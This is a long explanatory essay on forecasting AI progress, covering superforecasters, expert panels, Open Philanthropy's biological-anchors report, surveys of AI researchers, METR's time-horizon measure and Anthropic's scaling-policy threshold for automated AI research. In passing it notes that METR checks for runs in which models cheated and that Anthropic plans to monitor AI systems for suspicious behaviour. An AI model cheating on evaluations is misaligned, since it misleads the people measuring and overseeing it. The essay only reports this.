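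The superforecasters' training is a better explanation for their underestimates than a wish to please the funder. The funder was worried about AI, so forecasters trying to please it would have predicted faster progress. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that people who practise on short-range questions learn that things usually change more slowly than expected. That lesson helps in tournaments about the next six months, but could lead to bad forecasts over ten years or in a fast-moving field.

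The Brier score does little to correct the habit. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance each year and finally happens in the fiftieth, a forecaster who says 2 percent every year scores slightly worse over the first 49 years than one who always says zero. Even after the catastrophe, the first forecaster is only slightly ahead, with a total score of 0.98 against 1.00 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes. When an event happens, the penalty is −ln(*f*), where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave it. This is 3.9 for a forecast of 2 percent and infinite for a forecast of zero.

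If Sempere is right, IARPA's needs still influence forecasts of AI indirectly. The agency wanted quick results, so it rewarded people who were good at forecasting politics over short periods, and other institutions later asked the same sort of people to forecast AI decades ahead. But Sempere also notes that Samotsvety, his own group of successful forecasters, expects more from AI than the institute's superforecasters did. People with short-range practice can therefore disagree about AI, and the forecast depends a good deal on which of them are asked.

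### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions each month. Surveys of AI researchers usually question a different group each time. Asking the same people again shows who changes their mind, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests this may help to separate real changes of view from noise.

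The panel's first report contained a mistake that shows how hard it is to score vague events. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description at the end of that year. It then published the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But if every panelist were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23 percent even though nobody saw any chance of most of the panel choosing it. After critics pointed this out in November 2025, the institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

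In spring 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work they do, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median year as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047. Both dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which both groups thought 80 percent likely. The experts' forecast therefore implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), rather than the 50 percent a median usually implies.

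Both groups now expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier, and the superforecasters' estimates had moved about twice as far as the experts'. Their forecasts still lagged behind AI progress on some short-range questions. When the survey opened in April, the best AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled human about an hour and a half, with 80 percent reliability. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the research group METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

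Mathematics was a bigger surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of this happening that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Writing that November, Alexander lists this forecast among those that underestimated AI.

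The newest results cover the possible benefits of rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists benefits that include a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from diseases that medicine cannot yet eradicate. These forecasts are conditional on rapid progress, so they give little indication of how likely the benefits are.

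### Forecasts without a decision

Sempere's more basic complaint is that questions about AI are seldom tied to any decision. Someone thinking of starting a company can use the failure rate of similar companies to decide whether to go ahead. It is much less clear who would act differently after learning how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030, a question from a Metaculus tournament. Sempere finds this odd, because forecasting tournaments were originally meant to improve intelligence reports that officials used. He would rather ask whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew a grant, though he concedes that such questions may be harder to write and score.

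Researchers noticed the problem early. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), which used the Delphi method to ask experts what the field should study, listed making forecasts useful for action among its top priorities. General questions can be defended because many people need a rough idea of how fast AI is moving, even if no single decision depends on it. A government deciding whether to build up an AI safety institute should care whether human-level AI is likely in five years or fifty. This defence is reasonable for a few broad questions, but it does not justify asking forecasters how many papers will be published.

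Alexander suggests a more practical approach: asking conditional questions, such as how many serious AI accidents there will be if a government starts licensing large models, and how many if it doesn't. Such questions used to be slow and expensive to answer, since a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, but AI systems have changed that. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own test. On Metaculus that summer, ten professional forecasters finished only slightly ahead of the ten best AI systems, and Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead was not statistically significant.

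However, conditional forecasts can easily mislead decision-makers. For example, a government may introduce licences because accidents are already increasing. Accidents would then be more common with licences than without, even if the licences prevented some. AI systems were also noticeably worse at conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. It is now testing them on a computer strategy game, because researchers can replay a saved game with one decision changed and see the effect.

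### RAND tries scenarios and scores together

RAND, whose panels once gave median dates for distant future events, now trains its staff in scored forecasting. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, two analysts who did well in an internal tournament explain how they work. Joseph Matveyenko, who was the most accurate, starts with how often something has happened before and then adjusts for current events. Chris Adams advises against questions about very unlikely events. He would ask how many drones Americans will register, since new figures come out every month, rather than whether there will be a drone strike.

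Matveyenko considers horizons of three to twelve months useful for tactical and operational decisions. His organization advises governments, but he says he has not yet used the programme's forecasts directly in his research, which supports Sempere's complaint.

*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a paper by RAND and Metaculus, proposes a way to connect scores on short-range forecasts to long-range plans. Planners write scenarios, list the forces that would lead to each one, and look for early signs of those forces. They turn the signs into questions with clear answers. Forecasters then give probabilities, which the planners use to revise the scenarios. Shell could have worked this way in 1972. In its scenario of an oil crisis, one force was the producers' growing power, and an early sign of it was a government limiting output. Shell might therefore have asked forecasters whether Kuwait would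 cut production by a tenth before the following June.

The planners choose questions by the value of the information, which answers Sempere directly. In the earlier example, the refinery earns $100 million if oil stays cheap and loses $50 million if the price jumps. If the two are equally likely, building it is worth $25 million on average. A company that knew in advance whether the price would jump would build only if oil was going to stay cheap, which is worth $50 million on average, so perfect information is worth $25 million. But a question that could only move the chance of a jump to between 40 and 60 percent is worth nothing for this decision, because building loses money on average only when that chance is above two-thirds.

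The paper calls its approach exploratory. The hardest step is judging how much an early sign should change the probability of a scenario. Forecasters can earn a good score for predicting what Kuwait does by June, but planners still have to judge how much a cut would raise the probability of an oil crisis years later, and no tournament has scored that kind of judgment.

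## AI arrival dates forecast for a philanthropic funder

Forecasting tournaments rarely tie their questions about AI to a decision, but one of their funders, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had a large decision to make. It divides its money between causes such as scientific research, pandemic preparedness and AI, and in 2016 it was about to make the risks of AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016), then one of its leaders, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it within 20 years at 10 percent or more. Without that belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the funder's causes, but with a lower priority.

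The funder also had to choose between kinds of work, because some grants take much longer than others to do any good. Suppose it can pay for quick research, which helps only if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, or for training young researchers, who will be useful only if it arrives later. Let *p* be the chance of an early arrival, and suppose that quick research does *k* times as much good in its case as training does in the other. Quick research is the better choice if

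*p* × *k* > 1 − *p*

*k* only has to be above 1 if *p* is 50 percent, but it has to be above 9 if *p* is 10 percent. A value that high is possible if a grant achieves far more before governments and companies take an interest.

Shell's managers could discuss an oil crisis without agreeing on how likely it was, but a funder comparing these two grants needs a value for *p*. Another grant might take ten years to pay off instead of 20, so the funder needs a probability for every year. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarizes hundreds of pages of technical reports, which he describes as focused almost entirely on "forecasting one number", the year of transformative AI. Public debate then centred on the median year, although his 2016 argument had depended on the chance of an early arrival.

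### Does long-range forecasting work?

The funder first asked whether anyone can forecast that far ahead. In the 2019 review that also covered Kahn and Wiener's list, Muehlhauser searched for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts. He found a few and commissioned another, but thought it was hard to learn much from any of them.

Many of the old forecasts were as hard to score as Kahn and Wiener's. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be scored until somebody decides how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies, or paid by the same funders, had gone back to check them. That fits the suspicion that the funders were not paying mainly for accuracy.

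Muehlhauser's review gave the funder little reason to trust a date for transformative AI. But the funder still had to divide its money, and any division would imply some guess about the date. Gordon and Helmer had justified RAND's panels with the same argument in 1964.

### Comparing computers with brains

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report known as "biological anchors" on when transformative AI might arrive. She asked when a company would be able to afford the computing needed to train it.

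Cotra began by estimating how much computing that would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and estimated how much computing had gone into producing one. The answer depends on whether a brain is trained over one childhood or over all of evolution, so she used six estimates, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the weights. The amounts of computing are Cotra's own medians, which a commenter quotes in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), an online discussion started by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

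| Anchor | What training a transformative model would take | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | the computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-like network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-like network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
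| Long horizon | a brain-like network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | the computing all animals have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. For the three horizon anchors, the calculation is roughly

computing = *F* × *n* × *H*

*F* is the computing the model does for each second's worth of data, and Cotra based her estimate of it on the brain. *n* is the number of examples the model must learn from, which grows with the model's size. *H* is the horizon, or how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The effect of a change is clear at once for a model that labels photographs, but might take months to become clear for one that runs a company. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

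Next she projected what a company could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the computing required every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's output.

The last step is to calculate the year. Suppose that in 2025 a company can afford 10²⁵ operations and a transformative model would need 10³⁴. The gap is a factor of a billion, or about 30 doublings. Growth in spending closes half a doubling a year and cheaper computing closes 0.4. Better methods close another 0.4 if they halve the requirement every two and a half years. At 1.3 doublings a year, the company can afford the model after 23 years, in 2048.

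The date is 2040 if the model needs a thousand times less computing and 2056 if it needs a thousand times more. Somebody who gives the 2040, 2048 and 2056 cases weights of 30, 40 and 30 percent would put the chance of affordable transformative AI at 30 percent by 2040 and 70 percent by 2048, which gives two points on the curve the funder wanted.

Cotra used full probability distributions instead of three cases. She estimated the chance of transformative AI at about 8 percent before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. In a note with the draft, Cotra (2020) warned that its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think AI would be transformative once it could automate most AI research.

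The calculation projects when a certain amount of computing will become affordable. It forecasts AI's arrival only if computing is the main constraint on AI progress.

### Objections to the date

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the anchors are irrelevant because engineers don't build things the way nature does. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain, let alone in all of evolution, is no guide to how much a machine will need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation obsolete, and told Cotra that if he had to say which way her dates were off, they were too late.

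In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms he had heard. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI the way the calculation assumes, and that computing power was probably not the only obstacle. But he thought the method could still set rough limits. He argued that by 2060 a company could afford nearly any training run that anyone had thought necessary, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore find it at least mildly surprising if transformative AI had not arrived by then.

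Scott Alexander, who reviewed the report twice, offers a different defence in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the amount of computing required is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. The numerical example partly supports Alexander, since a thousandfold error moved the date by only eight years. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 factors of ten apart, which is about 33 years at the same pace.

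Yudkowsky's other objection has held up better. He argued that if different inputs can produce either 2028 or 2050, forecasters are choosing inputs to fit their intuition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, did use Cotra's framework with a much lower computing requirement, and in 2022 he was arguing for a date about ten years away.

Few critics had concentrated on the input that mattered most, which was how quickly better methods make training more efficient. According to Alexander, efficiency has risen by about 200 percent a year, while Cotra had assumed about 30 percent. She had written that she had "spent the least time thinking about" this part of the model. Her main source was a study of programs that classify images, which found that the computing required halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster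 on a narrow test they can aim at directly.

In the example, halving the requirement every 16 months would move the date from 2048 to 2043, and a threefold improvement each year would move it to 2037. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Its median was 2043, or 2030 with corrected inputs. So Yudkowsky was right that the inputs left a great deal of freedom. But Cotra stated hers openly, so others could find the mistake and recalculate. Her date may also turn out to be more accurate than his. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet, which he called not very serious, that AI would kill everyone by 2030. A commenter in the discussion estimates that Cotra's forecast will prove closer if AI capable of this arrives after 2037.

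The funder had more to lose if AI arrived before anyone had prepared, so a late date does not look like a safety margin. Karnofsky's account suggests another reason to forecast late. His feeling about 2060 would normally translate into a probability of 60 to 65 percent, but he lowered it to 50 because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof. A funder that wants academics and officials to listen may risk more by giving a date that sounds too early than one that sounds too late.

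### Surveys of AI researchers

Another way to forecast AI's arrival, besides building a model, is to ask the people who build AI. Karnofsky distrusted the surveys available in 2016 because respondents seemed to answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. That year Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, began a series of larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Alexander covers the first two in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and Grace and colleagues report the third in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

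Grace asked about nearly the same milestone in two ways. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other, which followed questions about particular occupations, was when this would be true of every occupation.

| Survey | Answers | Response rate | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
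| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the forecast date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks. In 2023 it was 69 years later. Perhaps people who have just thought about particular jobs notice obstacles that they overlook when asked about tasks. Whatever the reason, most respondents cannot have had a settled date in mind. A funder that had seen only one version of the question would have formed a very different view of expert opinion.

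A smaller inconsistency affects the probability curve. In 2016, researchers were asked when AI would have a 50 percent chance of reaching one image-recognition milestone, and they answered 2020. When asked instead how likely AI was to reach it by 2026, they also said 50 percent. The funder could have drawn curves about six years apart for the same milestone, depending on which question it used.

The surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones. By early 2023, the 2016 respondents had been too early on six and too late on six. In the 2022 survey, the median date was too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached, some of them before the survey took place. For example, a program beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five milestones that they had expected to take four to ten years.

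Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something moderately hard, and give the same answer whenever somebody asks. The two surveys were six years apart, and the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, so this seems to be about half true. If so, the 2016 respondents owed part of their success to luck. A few dates moved earlier. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal went from 2066 to 2037, which was still too late, since AI was doing this by 2026.

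In the most recent comparable survey, from spring 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals. That milestone is less demanding than AI that can do every task or every occupation, so we can't tell from this date whether experts now expect AI sooner than Grace's respondents did in 2023.

### A year that did not settle the argument

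People who follow AI closely have done better over short periods. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the following year, and Epoch AI reviewed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

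Their median forecast for the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. They expected 88 percent on a test of real software problems, but the best score was about 81 percent. Their forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was much less accurate. They expected it to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

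Revenue may be the most useful of these for dating transformative AI, because it reflects what customers will pay for, while a test score shows only what a model can do on the test. Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later, and found no significant difference in how accurately they forecast the test scores. Cotra came third out of the 421, which is some evidence of good judgment about the next year but little evidence of good judgment about 2040.

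The two groups may agree about test scores. Someone can expect rapid progress on tests and still give a late date because they doubt that the tests measure progress toward automating real work. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued that AI will take decades.

### The present spread

By November 2026 some prominent forecasters had moved much closer to the early dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI has advanced so fast in mathematics. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, reported that its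 forecasters had also moved their dates slightly earlier in 2026.

Two weeks later, in Patel's published debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Patel's forecast is therefore a real possibility under Erdil's estimates, and a funder using them would still have good reason to pay for quick research.

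These dates are for different milestones, but that does not explain why they are so far apart. Patel forecasts when AI will match the best expert in every field. That is harder than the panel's milestone of outperforming 90 percent of professionals, yet Patel's date is 20 years earlier than the panel's median.

### One funder and one community

Open Philanthropy has funded much of this work. In an earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander estimated that it had $20 billion and probably accounted for most of the money in AI safety. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra and Davidson, paid for AI questions on Metaculus, and supported the Forecasting Research Institute. It also recommended a $188,558 grant for Epoch AI's research on these questions, according to the Longterm Wiki.

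Yudkowsky thinks this narrowed the range of views. He says Open Philanthropy's staff told him to expect its decisions on funding his institute to be based roughly on Cotra's dates. Researchers who wanted grants would then have known what to say, and the funder would have tended to pick those who already agreed. Karnofsky also had close personal ties to his main technical advisers. He wrote in 2016 that they were three friends he had met through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. He admitted they were not a representative sample. One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic.

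Others in the discussion disagree. One says that staff refused to tell grantees what they believed, so that grantees would not adapt to those beliefs. Another thinks that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at earlier dates than Cotra's median, as one would expect from Karnofsky's 2016 argument. Like Yudkowsky's account, these are recollections by people close to the events.

There is firmer evidence that the funder paid people to disagree with it. In 2023 it ran a contest for work that might change its views on AI, which drew 135 entries (Schukraft 2023) and awarded $225,000 in prizes (Open Philanthropy, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023). It gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its write-up of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which suggests that it wanted more than agreement, since superforecasters in the tournament had been far less worried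 about AI than the specialists.

Few of the researchers in Grace's surveys can have depended on Open Philanthropy's money, so they are a useful comparison. Their median dates in 2022 were 2060 and 2164, while Cotra's was about 2040. They also gave dates that were too late for every narrower milestone that AI had reached. If the funder's money had caused the late forecasts, people without it should have been more accurate.

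The community may still have narrowed the range of forecasts in another way. Kokotajlo argued that everyone should derive their dates from some variation of Cotra's model, and forecasters who share a model tend to share its mistakes. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that the discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, a much narrower range than in the surveys of researchers. Self-selection could explain this without any influence from funding, since people who think transformative AI is a century away seldom spend their careers forecasting its arrival.

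## Forecasts in AI companies' safety policies and investor documents

Open Philanthropy wanted a date for transformative AI so that it could divide its grants. AI companies have far more money at stake, because they sign contracts for computing years before they know how many customers they will have. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing when it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, so Anthropic can afford them only if it keeps growing fast.

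A company can also reserve too little computing and then have to turn customers away or buy more on short contracts. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term computing helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

Anthropic also uses forecasts to decide when stricter safeguards should apply, since some safeguards take months to set up. These forecasts typically look a few months or years ahead, a short horizon for a pension fund. But some decisions that depend on them, such as building power stations for data centers, have effects that last for decades.

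### Measuring AI in human working time

Investors and safety staff both need a measure of progress that still works once this year's tests are too easy for the models. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task.

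METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each one is self-contained, and a computer can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates.

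Each model then tries each task six times, and METR checks for runs in which the model cheated. The last step is to fit a curve for the chance *p* that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human *t* hours:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 98 percent on tasks of about half an hour.

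The time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a human, though people often mistake it for the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than a human would. The human in the comparison is also closer to a new hire than to somebody who knows the project. A model's chance of success varies even among tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

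### From 27 hours to a month of work

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 METR had added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that publicly available models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A company might want to know when a model will manage a 160-hour task, which is about a month of full-time work. If the horizon doubles every *T* months, the wait is

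*T* × log₂(160/27)

The logarithm is about 2.6, so the task is 2.6 doublings away. At the current rate, that takes about nine months, until August 2027. METR originally estimated a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. At seven months per doubling, the wait is 18 months, until May 2028. When METR first extrapolated the trend, in March 2025, it expected models to reach a month of work in 2030.

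The evidence better supports the faster rate. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months, although the comparison is rough because the tasks changed. Growth could still slow if spending on computing stops rising so fast.

Ajeya Cotra's experience in 2026 shows how much a single measurement can mislead. In January Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on biological anchors and now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR measured a new model at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative. But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the November figure of 27 hours, on a different set of tasks, is close to her January forecast.

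### How much the curve can support

METR's chart of time horizons has reached many people who haven't read the methods behind it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart online, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Critics have attacked both the chart's numbers and their use to support predictions like this.

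*How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions from METR's estimates, because METR had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered in 2025. The fitted curve can also misrepresent a model's performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nearly 60 percent of tasks that took humans one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes, because failing every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down.

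In January 2026, one of the measure's main creators largely accepted the point about precision (METR, 2026). METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher asked readers to take the interval seriously. But the researcher also argued that the rate of growth matters more than any one model's score, because horizons have grown so much since 2019 that even large errors in single measurements hardly change the slope of the trend.

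A reanalysis supports this defense. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts and differences between people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. The table applies an error of that size to the wait for a 160-hour task.

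| True horizon in November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 13 months | 26 months |
| 27 hours | 9 months | 18 months |
| 62 hours | 5 months | 10 months |

At the current rate, the error changes the answer by about four months, while the choice of doubling time changes it by nine months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than METR's figure.

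The statistician William Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), analyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, so raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale is close to even outside the range of two to 30 minutes, so this is a better objection to the older part of the trend than to an extrapolation from 27 hours.

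The choice of tasks is a more serious problem for anyone planning a business. METR found that time horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed greatly in length. In one comparison, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Companies can also train models on any task that a computer can score, so results on such tasks tend to overstate the models' abilities. The METR author concedes that it is hard to design a scorable task that avoids this problem.

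METR's November update included some work that requires judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has estimated a doubling time for work that requires judgment.

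Most month-long jobs also involve other people, and as of January METR had no tasks in which a model worked with a human. An investor therefore could not tell from a 160-hour horizon in August 2027 whether a model could replace an employee for a month. The chart is more relevant to a company worried about AI speeding up AI research, since much of that research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results.

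### A threshold that a forecast can trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes the accompanying precautions. One threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic would meet this threshold if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress, so that models improved as much in one year as they otherwise would in two.

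The second requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to bring further acceleration. For the threshold to apply, Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.

This is sensible because safeguards can come too late if a company waits to be sure that the pace of progress has doubled. Suppose that progress is running at 1.6 times its old pace and that the pace rises by 10 percent a month. It passes twice the old pace after about two and a half months. If the company needs six more months of test results to confirm this, progress will by then be running at 3.5 times the old pace.

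Anthropic changed its assessment in its investor documents within about two weeks. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file before selling shares to the American public, Anthropic warned on October 26 that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

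A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where research is heading. But Anthropic has not told investors which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

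Crossing the threshold also places fairly loose requirements on Anthropic. The company plans to record all critical AI development, watch for suspicious behavior by staff and AI systems, improve its security and test its models' alignment more thoroughly. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. The forecast triggers more monitoring and reporting but does not oblige Anthropic to slow down.

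### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already looked for acceleration inside Anthropic. Its staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data.

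METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many tests, on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

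When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

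These figures do not clearly show whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. If AI explains 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. The policy also requires a comparison with this hypothetical pace, and a rough calculation puts actual progress at only about 1.6 times that pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the same assessment that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

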